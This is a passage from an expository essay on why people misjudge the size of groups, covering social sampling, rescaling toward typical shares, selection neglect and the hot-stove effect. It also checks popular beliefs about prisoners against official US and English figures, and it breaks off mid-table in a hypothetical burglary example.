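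The guesses about study time were also stable. Between the two surveys, students' average reported study time fell from 10.7 to 6.2 hours a week, but their average guess for the class was 7.9 hours both times. They went from underestimating how much their classmates studied to overestimating it, apparently without noticing the drop.

Giese and Hoffmann then fitted versions of the social sampling model to students' guesses, using what their classmates had reported. A version that drew on the whole class explained 76% of the variation in the first survey. One that favored closer classmates explained 77%, too small a gain to justify the extra complexity.

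This is good evidence against the idea that people accurately record what their friends do and then extrapolate. It is weaker evidence against social sampling in general, because students' beliefs about their acquaintances did predict their guesses about the class. A class of 112 is also a poor stand-in for a country, since each student knew roughly a third of the class. Some students may have underreported their drinking, though that wouldn't explain why the error in study time changed direction. People may well extrapolate from their impression of their acquaintances, but that impression seems to depend heavily on their own behavior.

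### Why guesses about rare groups are too high

Social sampling works less well for very rare groups. In 2022, YouGov asked Americans to guess the size of 43 groups. The average guess was that 21% of adults are transgender (the true figure is 0.6%) and 27% are Muslim (the true figure is 1%). When YouGov repeated some of the questions with 3,906 Americans in 2025, respondents again greatly overestimated small groups. A few very high guesses can inflate an average, but Navarro (2025) reports in *Some notes on probability judgement* that the median guesses in 2022 were also high, at 12% for transgender adults and 20% for Muslims.

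Most people would get much lower figures by extrapolating from their acquaintances. If 1% of adults belong to a group, someone with 50 randomly chosen acquaintances has a 61% chance of knowing none of them. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* points out that a small random sample is more likely to contain too few members of a minority than too many. The typical person who extrapolates from their acquaintances should therefore guess too low.

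The two models by Galesic and colleagues give different guesses for a person whose social circle contains no cases. The 2018 model gives 0%, because any fraction of zero is zero. The 2012 formula moves every share toward the average, which is 50% when there are two categories, so with s at 0.5 the guess is 25%. Real answers are sometimes high and sometimes close to zero. In the Dutch data, between 4% and 32% of participants, depending on the characteristic, gave a figure at or near zero for some category. The 2018 model predicted most of these answers, and the 2012 model predicted none.

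Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, argue that people who are unsure of a percentage move their guess toward what they expect a typical percentage to be. They call this *uncertainty-based rescaling* and use it to explain high guesses about rare groups, without referring to the groups themselves or to who knows whom. Their example is Cambodian Americans, who make up about 0.07% of the US population. A person who has met hardly any might start with a figure below 1%. But most groups that people ask about are much larger, so the person may reasonably suspect that their experience is unrepresentative and raise the guess.

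The adjustment uses odds, so a share of 1% becomes 1 to 99. Landy and colleagues take the logarithm of the odds, because people tend to judge quantities by ratios rather than differences. The guess is then a weighted average:

log odds of guess = γ × log odds of impression + (1 − γ) × log odds of prior

The impression is the share that the person's information suggests, the *prior* is the typical share they expect, and γ is the weight they give to their information. Suppose the impression is 1%, the prior is 50% and γ is 0.5. The natural logarithm of 1/99 is about −4.6, and the log odds of 50% are zero, so the weighted average is −2.3. This corresponds to odds of about 1 to 10, or a guess of 9%. The same settings give these results:

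| Impression | Guess |
|---|---|
| 0.07% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 99% | 91% |

Even someone who knew the exact size of every group could therefore greatly overestimate the small ones. The size of the overestimate depends on the prior. If the person expected a typical group to make up 10% of the population instead of 50%, an impression of 1% would become a guess of about 3%.

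Landy and colleagues tested the idea on an Ipsos survey in which 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated the size of seven groups. In 95 of 98 cases, people overestimated small groups or underestimated large ones. Their guesses typically differed from the true figures by 17 percentage points, but from the formula's predictions by only 6. Part of the improvement was inevitable, because the researchers fitted the formula to the same data. However, a European survey about the share of residents born abroad gave a similar result, with errors falling from 9 points to 5.

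In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. Rescaling predicted the errors much better than explanations based on attitudes to particular groups. People also made the same errors about subjects with little political meaning, such as how many Americans have a valid passport or own a washing machine, and fear of a minority can't explain those errors.

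Navarro shows that an even simpler process can produce high averages. If half the respondents know that a group makes up 1% of adults and the rest choose a random number between 0 and 100, the average guess is about 25%. Navarro's model is deliberately unrealistic, and it also seems incomplete, because its median guess would be 1%. The actual median for transgender people was 12%, so many respondents who weren't choosing at random must also have guessed too high.

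Whether rescaling is rational, as Landy and colleagues claim, depends on how much information people have. Suppose someone starts out thinking every possible rate is equally likely, then meets n randomly chosen people, none of whom belongs to the group. By Bayes' rule, their best estimate of the rate is 1/(n + 2). That is 10% after eight people and less than 0.2% after 600. Someone with hundreds of acquaintances who guesses 10% must therefore be recalling very few of them or giving them very little weight.

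### Telling the explanations apart

Rescaling and social sampling are compatible, because rescaling doesn't specify where a person's impression comes from. In the town where 10% of adults have been to prison, most residents see a share of 5% among their acquaintances. With a prior of 50% and γ at 0.5, they would guess 19%, which is nearly twice the true rate even though their acquaintances make imprisonment look half as common as it is. So a high guess doesn't prove that someone knows many former prisoners.

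The effect of their acquaintances is visible only when their guess is compared with that of a well-informed resident, who would start from 10% and guess 25%. Landy and colleagues found something similar for immigrants. People in all 14 countries overestimated the share of immigrants, but in most countries they guessed lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size. Landy and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that many people know few immigrants.

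Rescaling by itself can't explain why people with different circles give different answers, as they did in the Dutch and three-country surveys. Social sampling could explain it, but so could the tendency to assume that other people are like oneself. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need data like Giese and Hoffmann's, in which acquaintances report their own behavior, but from a population much larger than one class.

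Another approach is to ask people which of two groups is larger. If someone rescales every impression in the same way, the larger impression still produces the larger guess, so mistakes about the order must come from the impressions. Americans seem to order groups fairly well. In the YouGov survey, they guessed that 30% of adults are vegetarian and 21% are transgender. The true figures are about 5% and 1%, so, as Navarro points out, both guesses are far too high but in the right order. The British participants who compared holiday destinations also usually got the order right.

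The wording of a question could also help distinguish the two explanations. In the 2018 model, a woman who knows no former prisoners will answer 0% if asked what share of adults have been to prison. If asked what share have never been to prison, she will recall only nine in ten cases and answer 90%, which implies that 10% have been. Rescaling toward 50% gives the same implied rate for both questions. Galesic and colleagues tested such an effect on 104 Americans and found that the wording changed the amount of false consensus, as their model predicts. They did not test it on very rare groups, where the two explanations differ most.

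A third explanation is that members of minorities stand out, so people notice and remember them. Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues, in *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups in perception and memory*, report 12 experiments with 942 participants that support it. In two of them, 45% of the faces shown were Black, but participants' average estimate was above 50%. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that rescaling can't explain this, because moving a guess toward a prior of 50% or less can't take it past 50%. They accept that both processes probably affect real guesses.

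Researchers still disagree about whether it matters that the minority is a social one. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, point out that people also overestimate the share of blue marbles among mostly red ones. Kardosh and Sklar reply that participants overestimated a 25% share of Black faces more than a 25% share of White faces, and that a second experiment confirmed the difference.

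Salience also depends on recognizing members of the group, and people often can't recognize former prisoners. *Unobtrusive measures of prejudice* (Furnham, Arnulf and Robinson, 2021) reports a British survey of about 600 adults, who greatly overestimated the shares of gay people and Muslims but not the share of people with a criminal record. Someone who has never knowingly met a former prisoner has no memorable examples to overcount, so a guess that is too high more likely comes from rescaling or from something they have heard.

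## Whether people allow for how their evidence reached them

People who judge a population by their acquaintances may know that those acquaintances are unusual. Some models of social sampling assume that people partly correct for this by setting aside the acquaintances most like themselves, but researchers inferred this correction from people's guesses. A more direct test is to show people a sample, tell them how well it represents the population, and see whether they use that information.

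### The prison guard experiment

Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett ran such a test in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980). Participants watched a videotaped interview with a prison guard, who came across as humane in one version and inhumane in the other. The researchers told some viewers of each version that the guard was typical, others that he was atypical, and the rest nothing about how typical he was. The viewers then gave their opinions of prison guards in general.

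People who watched the humane guard thought better of guards in general than people who watched the inhumane one, and hearing that the man was atypical made little difference. Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes* reports that, in a companion study, a vivid story about one welfare recipient who abused the system lowered readers' opinion of welfare whether or not they had heard that the person was typical.

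People can sometimes reasonably learn from an atypical case. Suppose a viewer expects the average guard to score 5 out of 10 for humaneness and the best guards to score 7. If the guard in the interview is one of the best and seems to deserve a 9, the viewer can reasonably raise the estimate for guards in general a little. But if the guard is typical, the estimate should rise much further, to near 9. The viewers in the experiment made the mistake of forming such similar opinions whether the guard was described as typical or atypical.

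People can also make the opposite mistake, ignoring good information about a group when they judge one of its members. *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) describes a 1975 experiment in which people read about a study whose participants had heard a stranger apparently having a seizure. Some readers learned that most of those participants had never helped or had helped only after a long delay. This had no effect on their predictions of whether a particular participant would help quickly.

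Opinions about guards or welfare have no correct answer, so the 1980 studies can't measure how much of the necessary correction people make. Measuring that requires a task in which the researcher knows the best possible estimate.

### Fiedler's two stages

The psychologist Klaus Fiedler offered a general explanation for such mistakes in *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000). He argued that people are unable to understand and correct for how their samples arise, so any bias in a sample carries over into their judgments.

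In *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches*, Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell divide judgment into two stages. The environment first supplies a sample, and the mind then processes it. If the sample is biased, a person can process it without error and still reach a wrong conclusion.

The accountant in the imaginary town observes a rate of 4%, while the true rate is 10%. If she guesses 4% for the whole town, her error comes entirely from the first stage. If she guesses 2%, she has added a second error, perhaps by forgetting half of the former prisoners she knows. Researchers can separate the two stages only if they have a record of both the sample and the guess.

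Fiedler and colleagues describe one experiment with such a record, in which participants judged how likable 36 imaginary people were, each from a small random set of traits. Their judgments closely followed the traits they happened to see and became more extreme when they saw more traits, as judgments should when there is more evidence. Participants also gave extra weight to more informative traits, such as rare ones.

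This supports the idea that people process samples fairly well, at least when the sample is a short list in front of them. Memory of acquaintances is less reliable. The Konstanz psychology students' beliefs about their friends' habits were only weakly related to what the friends reported. Fiedler's account may therefore overstate how well people perform the second stage when they have to recall the sample themselves.

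The account also offers a different explanation for some of the evidence for the availability heuristic. People tend to think murder is more common than suicide, and psychologists have attributed this to murders being easier to remember. But newspapers report murders more often than suicides, so a reader who remembered every report equally well would make the same mistake.

### Ignoring numbers that aren't on the screen

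In *What You See Is All There Is*, the economist Enke (2020) tested whether people can correct for a biased sample when they know exactly how it arose. In each task, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate the average of the six. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess, plus some from the other side if there were fewer than three.

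In one task, the first number was 150, so most participants guessed that the average was above 100. The computer then showed them 110, 150 and 110. They could work out that the two missing numbers were below 100, and therefore 70 on average. The best estimate of the overall average is (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6, or 110, whereas averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130.

A control group received the same information, except that the screen displayed a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing number. Their median estimate in this task was 110, compared with 120 among participants who had to work out the missing numbers themselves. Everyone had shown in test questions that they understood the rule, and Enke paid them for accuracy, so neither ignorance of the rule nor indifference easily explains the gap.

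To compare tasks, Enke put each estimate on a scale:

estimate = (1 − χ) × best estimate + χ × average of the visible numbers

A χ of 0 means that the participant fully corrected for the missing numbers, and a χ of 1 means that they ignored them. The average in the main condition was 0.49, but hardly anyone consistently made half the correction. Among the 224 participants across three versions of the task, about a third were close to the best estimate, 51 (23%) ignored the missing numbers almost completely, and many others followed no consistent rule. Of the participants who followed a consistent rule, 87% were at one extreme or the other.

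These results could mean that people think of the missing numbers but find the correction too hard, or that they never think of them. To find out which, Enke ran a version with eight draws in which the computer showed four at random. This selection was unbiased, so participants only had to count each missing number as 100, the average of all possible draws. If the visible numbers averaged 130, for example, the best estimate was 115. A considerable share of participants still gave the average of the visible numbers, which suggests that many had never considered the missing ones.

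Other changes to the task reduced neglect to different degrees.

| Change to the task | Effect on neglect |
|---|---|
| One task at a time instead of two | Average of 0.42 instead of 0.49 |
| Six earlier tasks with the answers revealed | No reduction |
| Only two possible values instead of seven | Lower by 0.2 to 0.3 |
| An average of two numbers instead of six | Lower by 0.2 to 0.3 |
| An on-screen reminder of the numbers not shown | Lower by about half |

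The versions with fewer values or fewer numbers made the arithmetic easier but not the correction, because every missing number was still a 70. Enke concludes that arithmetic distracts people from asking what they haven't seen. Participants spent an average of 48 seconds per task. Those who took longer did slightly better, but Enke estimates that a person who ignored the missing numbers would have needed about four more minutes per task to correct fully.

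The reminder worked partly because participants could calculate what was missing. Someone estimating the imprisonment rate from their acquaintances might also benefit from thinking about the people they never meet, but they don't know how many of those people have been to prison. They would need an outside figure to fully correct their estimate, even if they reasoned as well as Enke's best participants.

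### Learning from other people's successes

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong selection neglect in an investment game. Participants could learn from the results of other people's investments, but those people had invested only in projects that looked promising to them. According to an earlier version of the paper, participants had full information about how the results arose.

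Suppose 50 of 100 projects would succeed. Earlier investors have private tips, which lead them to back 40 of the good projects and 10 of the bad ones. A newcomer who looks at their results sees 40 successes in 50 investments and may conclude that 80% of all projects succeed, rather than 50%. If the investors had better tips and backed 45 good projects and 5 bad ones, the newcomer would see a success rate of 90%. Barron and colleagues found that the bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated.

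They also found that the effect was milder when people's information was more closely related. If the newcomer gets the same tips as the earlier investors, she will consider the same kinds of projects, and about 80% of those succeed. Ignoring selection does no harm when the sample and the cases people are judging were selected in the same way. For the same reason, the accountant's observed rate of 4% could be a good guide to the next person she meets through work, though it is a poor guide to the rate in the town.

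### When people do reason statistically

Nisbett, who had helped run the prison guard experiment, took a more hopeful view three years later. He and his colleagues argued that people have rough intuitive versions of statistical principles but use them selectively. People are more likely to use them when they can see the possible outcomes and how the sample arose, when chance plays an obvious part, or when their culture expects statistical reasoning. Training in statistics also makes people more likely to apply them to everyday problems.

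One of their examples is a grandparent who has nine grandchildren, all boys, and says this is baffling. Most listeners would agree it needs explaining. If the grandparent had only three grandchildren, the same remark would sound odd, because three boys could easily be chance. Similarly, most people would rather interview a job candidate for 20 minutes than for five, because a longer interview gives them more to go on.

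The same intuition often fails in a less familiar problem. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people whether a hospital with 15 births a day or one with 45 would have more days on which at least 60% of the babies were boys. Most people answered that both would have the same number of such days. If boys and girls are equally likely, the small hospital has such days about 30% of the time and the large one about 12%.

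Children seem to acquire these intuitions from simple devices such as spinners. The psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder used a magnet to make a pointer stop repeatedly on one color. Children under about seven saw nothing strange in this, and one explanation they gave was that the pointer "got tired." Between seven and ten, children came to understand that more spins give the pointer more chances to reach every color.

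But most of these examples concern sample size, and a person can understand that small samples are unreliable without noticing that a large one is biased. Nisbett and colleagues suggest that proverbs such as "Don't judge a book by its cover" may sometimes help people resist a biased sample, but they don't present this as a finding.

Enke's experiment is a better test of their claim as it applies to selection, because his participants knew exactly how the sample was drawn. In the main condition, this knowledge was enough for only about a third of them to correct for the missing numbers, but in the two easier versions the median participant corrected for them fully. Knowing how a sample arose therefore seems to help most when little else demands attention. People rarely have either advantage when they think about their acquaintances, since no one tells them why they met those people and not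 others.

### When a bad experience ends the sampling

The samples discussed so far were fixed before the person judged them, but people also choose whom to meet again based on how earlier meetings went. In 2005, Jerker Denrell used this to explain why unfavorable impressions last. People avoid those they dislike, so they never find out if their first impression was too negative, whereas meeting someone they like again can reveal that their first impression was too positive. Psychologists call this the *hot-stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove lid and afterward avoided even cold ones.

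Suppose 80% of encounters with former prisoners in a town are pleasant. Every resident meets one former prisoner in the first month. Those who have a pleasant encounter meet another former prisoner in the second month, while the rest avoid former prisoners from then on. Each resident judges the group by the share of their own encounters that were pleasant.

| Resident's encounters | Share of residents | Impression |
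|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, then pleasant | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 100% pleasant |
| Pleasant, then unpleasant | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | 50% pleasant |
| Unpleasant, then none | 20% | 0% pleasant |

The average impression is 0.64 × 100% + 0.16 × 50%, or 72%, which is eight points below the true 80%. If nobody avoided anyone, four in five of the residents whose first encounter was unpleasant would have a pleasant second one, which would raise their impression from 0% to 50% and the average to 80%. In general, if a share p of encounters is pleasant, avoidance lowers the average impression after two months by p(1 − p)/2.

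The average becomes less accurate over time because only overly favorable impressions get corrected. If the residents who began with a pleasant encounter go on meeting former prisoners for years, however those meetings go, their impressions will settle near 80%. The other residents' impressions will stay at 0%, so the average will fall to about 64%.

The encounters are representative. In the first two months, 100 residents have 180 encounters, of which 144, or 80%, are pleasant. If the residents pooled their experiences and gave every encounter equal weight, they would get the right answer. The average impression is too low because a resident who stopped after one bad encounter counts as much as one who had two good ones.

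Avoiding people after a bad encounter can be sensible if another would be harmful. The resident's mistake is to put too much trust in a single case. Someone who began by thinking every rate of pleasant encounters equally likely should, after one unpleasant encounter, estimate the rate at one third and be very unsure of that estimate. Avoidance also lowers the chance of getting to know former prisoners, so one bad encounter can lead people to underestimate both how common former prisoners are and how pleasant they are.

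### Employers and their own workers

The economist Louis-Pierre Lepage has applied similar reasoning to employers, who learn about groups of workers by hiring from them. An employer whose first hires from a group do badly may hire fewer people from it, and so has little chance to discover that those workers were unusual. If the first hires do unusually well, the employer keeps hiring from the group and eventually sees more ordinary results. Two employers who start with the same beliefs and draw on the same applicant pool can therefore end up with lasting differences in whom they hire.

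This explanation assumes that employers' general views follow their own experience, which is not always true. For *Bayesian Bigot?* (2009), Devah Pager and Diana Karafin interviewed 55 hiring managers about Black and white workers. They found that managers' negative views of Black workers in general often didn't match their experience with the Black workers they had employed. That experience might have corrected these managers' views, but it had not.

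A manager could defend this by pointing out that her employees are a selected sample. If she hires only the best applicants, good work by her Black employees is weak evidence about Black workers as a whole. Most of Enke's participants failed to make this kind of allowance for selection. But the manager's argument applies equally to her white employees, so she can't use it to discount good work by only one group. She would also need other evidence for her negative view, since discounting her own experience only leaves her with less evidence.

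The viewers of the prison guard interview generalized too readily from one man, despite a warning that he was atypical. The managers made nearly the opposite mistake, drawing too few conclusions from people they had worked with. People may generalize more readily when they don't already have a firm view of the group, but neither study tested this.

### Stopping too early

People can also stop sampling too early without having had a bad experience, because the first few cases seem to show a clear pattern. Bai, Uddenberg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Too Much From Too Little*, which reports six experiments with 1,565 participants. They paired computer-generated faces, which differed roughly in width, with amounts of money that each person had supposedly shared. Across the full set, width was unrelated to generosity.

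In the first experiment, 120 participants saw 11 faces that the researchers had picked so that people with narrower faces always shared more. The researchers then offered 110 more faces and warned that "decisions based on small samples are not always accurate." About half of the participants had to look at all of them, while the others could stop at any time. Those who could stop saw an average of 23 of the 121 faces. When they later decided how much money to share with new people, they relied more on face width than did the participants who had seen the whole set.

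In the second experiment, 320 people first saw only five faces, in which the pattern favored narrow faces, favored wide ones or was almost absent. Participants learned whichever pattern they saw. Those free to stop looked at an average of 11 of the 20 additional faces. Whether the first pattern favored narrow or wide faces, they again held on to it more strongly than participants who had to see all 20. Seeing every face weakened the false belief but didn't remove it. Oddly, participants who began with almost no pattern and had to look at all the faces came to believe in a link that didn't exist.

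These results are strong evidence that people stop early, but weaker evidence that stopping early is a mistake. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the 11 faces were a random selection. If that had been true and width were unrelated to generosity, the perfect ordering participants saw would occur only about once in 40 million times. A participant who trusted the instructions therefore had good reason to believe in the pattern. With five faces, a perfect ordering in the same direction would occur by chance once in 120 times.

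It is easier to argue that people are making a real mistake when the first sample is even smaller. Bai and colleagues found that people learned false patterns from as few as three faces. Three pairs of unrelated values line up perfectly in one direction or the other a third of the time, so a careful person would want to see more faces.

People also seem to misjudge how much evidence they will look at before making up their minds. In an earlier study that Bai and colleagues cite, people expected to look at 16 paintings before deciding whether they liked a style, but decided after three. Three acquaintances would be far too few to judge how common it is to know a prisoner. In the US survey of the late 1990s, 70% of respondents knew no man in prison, so someone who asked three of them at random would have had about a one-in-three chance (0.7³) of hearing "none" every time. The chance would usually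 be higher with three friends from the same social circle.

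## Checking beliefs about prisons against official figures

Governments publish detailed tables of who is in prison and why, so anyone can check many beliefs about prisoners without relying on people they know. The tables are free and take a few minutes to read. Matching a belief to the right table is harder, because a correct figure may measure something other than what the person had in mind.

### A procedure for checking a belief

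1. Write the belief down as a number before looking anything up. "Prisons are full of drug offenders" could mean 30% or 80%, and someone who looks first can easily decide that they meant something close to the answer.
2. Name the population and the date, such as everyone in state prisons at the end of 2022.
3. Choose between the people in prison on one day (stock), the people who enter or leave over a year (flow) and the people who ever go to prison (lifetime risk).
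4. Find a table that covers the same population and measure, and read the notes to see how it defines its categories.
5. Compare the two numbers. If they differ, check whether a definition could explain the gap before deciding that the belief was wrong.

The second step includes deciding what the number is a share of. At the end of 2023, 33% of sentenced prisoners in the United States were Black, according to Mueller and Kluckow. On the same day, 1.9% of Black men and boys were in prison. Someone who half remembers the first figure could mistake it for the second.

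### Drug offenses in state and federal prisons

A man who thinks that most American prisoners are there because of drugs could write down "more than 50% of people in state prisons at the end of 2022 were serving time mainly for a drug offense." His belief is about who is in prison at a given time, so he needs a stock, which is a count of the people held on one date. Mueller and Kluckow list state prisoners by their most serious offense, and drug offenses account for 131,400 of 1,039,500 people, or 12.6%. His 50% is about four times the official share. More people were in state prison for murder (157,600) than for all drug offenses, and only 3.6% of state prisoners were there for possessing drugs.

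He would have been nearly right about federal prisons.

| People with sentences of more than a year | Drug offenses | Violent offenses |
|---|---|---|
| State prisons, end of 2022 | 12.6% | 62.3% |
| Federal prisons, September 2023 | 45.2% | 7.6% |
| Both together (calculated from the rows above) | 17% | 56% |

The combined figures are close to the state ones because states have authority over about 88% of prisoners. The Prison Policy Initiative, a research and advocacy group, puts the share at 20% when it includes local jails.

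Someone who has been in prison could easily misjudge what share of prisoners are there for drug offenses. Among women in federal prisons, the group Piper Kerman lived with, 64% were serving time for drug offenses in 2023. Among men in state prisons, who make up most American prisoners, the share was 12%. States also differ, with drug offenders making up 31% of sentenced prisoners in Idaho and 2% in California.

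In the table, a person's "most serious" offense is the one with the longest sentence, so a man serving ten years for robbery and three for selling drugs counts only under robbery. When a state doesn't say which sentence is longest, the Bureau of Justice Statistics ranks violent offenses first, then property offenses, then drug offenses. The 12.6% therefore leaves out some people with drug convictions. It also doesn't measure addiction. The Prison Policy Initiative reports that 47% of people in prison had a substance use disorder in the year before admission. The belief that about half of prisoners have had a problem with drugs or alcohol is therefore close to the truth, but far fewer than half are in prison for drug crimes.

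A one-day count also underrepresents people who serve short stays, so the man's figure might be closer to the truth if he meant admissions. If drug offenders stay half as long as other prisoners on average, and make up 12.6% of the people inside, they make up about 22% of the people admitted. For them to make up half of admissions, other prisoners would have to stay about seven times as long as drug offenders.

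### Women and other groups

The second belief is that women make up a fifth of state prisoners. At the end of 2023, women were 80,500 of the 1,097,600 people in state prisons, or 7.3%, so this guess is nearly three times the actual share. The federal share is 6.8%, so the distinction between state and federal prisons hardly matters here, though it made a large difference for drug offenses. The distinction between prisons and jails does matter, because women are 14% of the people in jail on a given day and nearly a quarter of jail admissions. A guess of 20% would be reasonable for someone who was thinking of people being booked into jail.

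State shares also differ from the national share. Women were about 3% of prisoners in Massachusetts and 15% in Idaho. An Idaho resident who guessed 15% for the whole country could be right about nearby prisons and still be off by a factor of two.

A belief about a trend can be right or wrong depending on the starting year. The number of women in American prisons rose by almost 4% in 2023, about twice as fast as the number of men, but there were still 18% fewer women in prison than in 2013.

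The same tables cover age and race. At the end of 2023, 18% of sentenced prisoners were under 30, 66% were from 30 to 54, and 16% were 55 or older. White people made up 31% and Hispanic people 23%. The figures for race are less exact than they look, because prison records don't always match how prisoners describe themselves. BJS adjusts the records using its own surveys of prisoners, the latest from 2016.

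### What people guess about foreign-born prisoners

For *Perils of Perception* (2017), the polling company Ipsos asked people how many of every 100 prisoners in their country were born abroad. Americans guessed 32 on average, while Ipsos gives the official figure as 5.2. Britons guessed 34, when the official figure was 11.8. People guessed too high in 35 of 37 countries.

The American "official figure" should also go through the fourth step of the procedure. Mueller and Kluckow's table records citizenship, not birthplace. Non-citizens made up 5.6% of prisoners in the federal system and the 47 states that reported numbers for 2023. Immigrants who have become citizens are also foreign-born, so the foreign-born share should be higher. Ipsos' 5.2% is so close to the non-citizen share that it may be the share of non-citizens instead. Even if the foreign-born share were twice what Ipsos gives,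 the average American guess would still be three times too high.

Part of the error probably comes from rescaling, the tendency to move an uncertain percentage toward a typical one. With the settings used earlier (a prior of 50% and equal weight on the prior and the impression), a person with an accurate impression of 5.2% would guess 19%. Respondents who trusted their information even less could reach 32%. But rescaling toward 50% can't explain the largest error on this question, which was in Saudi Arabia, where 72% of prisoners were foreign-born and the average guess was 26%. Rescaling an accurate impression would have produced a guess between 50% and 72%, so Saudi respondents must have had a wrong impression or expected a typical share to be much lower than 50%.

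### What people guess in England and Wales

Roberts, Crellin and colleagues (2024) asked about more characteristics in *Who's in Prison and What's the Purpose of Imprisonment?* The polling company YouGov put their questions to 1,871 adults in England and Wales in January 2024. Nearly three quarters said they knew not very much or nothing at all about prisons.

| Question | Official figure | Guesses |
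|---|---|---|
| Share of prisoners who are women | 4% | Average of 30% |
| Share serving time for violence | 32% | 58% of people said 40% or more |
| Share serving time for drug offenses | 17% | 61% of people said 40% or more |
| Share serving time for sexual offenses | 20% | 40% of people said 30% or more |
| Share serving 12 months or less | 5% | 61% of people said 40% or more |
| Share who reoffend within a year of release | 36.8% | Average of 48% |

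The average guesses for the shares of prisoners held for violence, drugs and sexual offenses add up to about 105%, counting "50% or more" as 50% and every other answer as the middle of its range. These guesses can't all be right, since they total more than 100% even without burglary, theft and other offenses. The true total is 69%. People seem to have answered each question separately, without considering what was left for the others. Anyone can check their own beliefs for this kind of mistake without official figures, by writing down a share for every group and seeing whether the shares add up to 100%.

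Roberts and colleagues suggest that the error about short sentences may arise partly because some people were thinking of the share of prison sentences that are short, which is higher than the share of prisoners serving one. That share can be estimated from the report's reoffending figures. Of adults released after a sentence of less than 12 months, 55.5% reoffended within a year, compared with 20.4% of those released after longer sentences. The overall rate was 36.8%, which implies that about 47% of the people released had served short sentences. The 61% of respondents who said "40% or more" therefore greatly overestimated the share of prisoners serving short sentences, though their answer could have been right for people leaving prison.

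Most people also thought that prisoners with longer sentences were more likely to reoffend, when in fact they are less likely to. The difference between stock and flow doesn't explain this error. The size of the error on the overall rate is uncertain, because respondents estimated how many prisoners are reconvicted within a year, while the official figure also includes offenses that end in a caution or warning. The rate for convictions alone must be 36.8% or lower, so the average guess was at least 11 points too high.

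Offense categories can also differ between countries. The American category of violent offenses includes rape and sexual assault, which the figures for England and Wales list separately. This makes the share of prisoners held for violent offenses look about twice as high in American state prisons (62%) as in England and Wales (32%). Adding the 20% serving time for sexual offenses brings the share for England and Wales to 52% and removes most of the gap.

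### American opinion on drug offenders

Business Insider's *A new poll shows that even liberals won't support the measures* describes a 2016 poll in which most voters blamed mass incarceration on long sentences for nonviolent drug offenders. This belief is about a cause, so a table of offenses can test it only indirectly. If every drug offender had left prison at the end of 2023, the imprisonment rate would have fallen from 360 per 100,000 residents to about 300, roughly half the actual fall between 2013 and 2023.

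The table may understate the effect of drug laws, because an old drug conviction can lengthen a later sentence for burglary, and the prisoner is then counted only under burglary. But more than half of these prisoners are serving time for violence, so drug laws would need very large indirect effects to be the main cause of their imprisonment.

Other polls are harder to compare with official figures. *Voters Want Big Changes in Federal Sentencing, Prison System* (2016), by the Pew Charitable Trusts, reports that 61% of voters thought prisons held too many drug offenders. The poll was about federal prisons, where drug offenses are the largest category, but "too many" is a judgment that no count can confirm or refute. Voters could think the share was too high even if they knew it was 45%, or acceptable even if they believed it was 80%.

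Americans seem to make a different error about jails. In a December 2016 online survey of more than 3,000 people, designed by the research institute RTI, only 13% knew that three in four people in jail are there for nonviolent offenses, such as traffic, property and drug offenses. If people think of everyone behind bars as one group, they could easily overestimate the share of drug offenders in state prisons and underestimate the share of nonviolent offenders in jails.

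### Why acquaintances can't explain all of these errors

In YouGov's *Prisons* (2023), a survey of 1,000 US adult citizens, 4% said they had served time, 6% preferred not to answer, and 48% said that neither they nor anyone they knew had ever served time. People in this last group have no personal sample of prisoners, but they still have beliefs about who prisoners are. Most of the others probably know too few prisoners to judge what share are women or were born abroad.

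In the English survey, 36% of respondents named the national media as their main source of information about prisons, 15% named films and television, and only 7% named conversations with friends and family. People don't always know what has shaped their opinions, so these figures are a rough guide to where their beliefs come from. Earlier studies found little sign that people use cases from the news to judge how common risks are, but people who know nobody with a trait have little other evidence of how common it is.

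News and films are selected samples too. A reporter is more likely to cover a murder trial than a shoplifting case. Roberts and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that recent coverage of crimes by women may have raised guesses about female prisoners. Recent headlines probably don't explain every wrong guess, since people also overestimate many small groups that the news rarely mentions.

In Ipsos' *The Perils of Perception 2017* (2017), Bobby Duffy, who ran the company's social research, argues that frightening coverage makes people think a problem is more common than it is. That may partly explain the errors about immigrant prisoners. Respondents in the same survey also guessed that 34% of adults have diabetes, when 8% do. But fear doesn't easily explain why they guessed that 75% of people have a Facebook account, when 46% do.

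The Facebook question illustrates an error from personal experience. Ipsos interviewed most people online, and in countries where few people used the internet, its respondents were wealthier and better connected than the rest of the population. In India, respondents guessed that 64% of people aged 13 or over had a Facebook account, but the actual figure was 8%. They probably knew many people with accounts and assumed the rest of the country was similar. Hardly any Americans know enough prisoners to have made the same mistake about how many are foreign-born.

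### Prisoners as a selected sample of offenders

An official count can correct a belief about who is in prison. It is much weaker evidence about who commits crimes, because people reach prison only if someone reports the crime, the police catch them, prosecutors charge them and a court imposes a prison sentence. Each stage leaves out some offenders, and a one-day count is more likely to include people serving longer sentences.

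Small differences at each stage can multiply into a large one. In an imaginary city, 2,000 people commit burglaries each year, and half of them live in a district with many police patrols.

| | Heavily patrolled district | Rest of the city |
|---|---|---|
| Burglars each year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share the police catch | 20% | 10% |
| Share of those caught whom courts send to prison | 50% | 40% |
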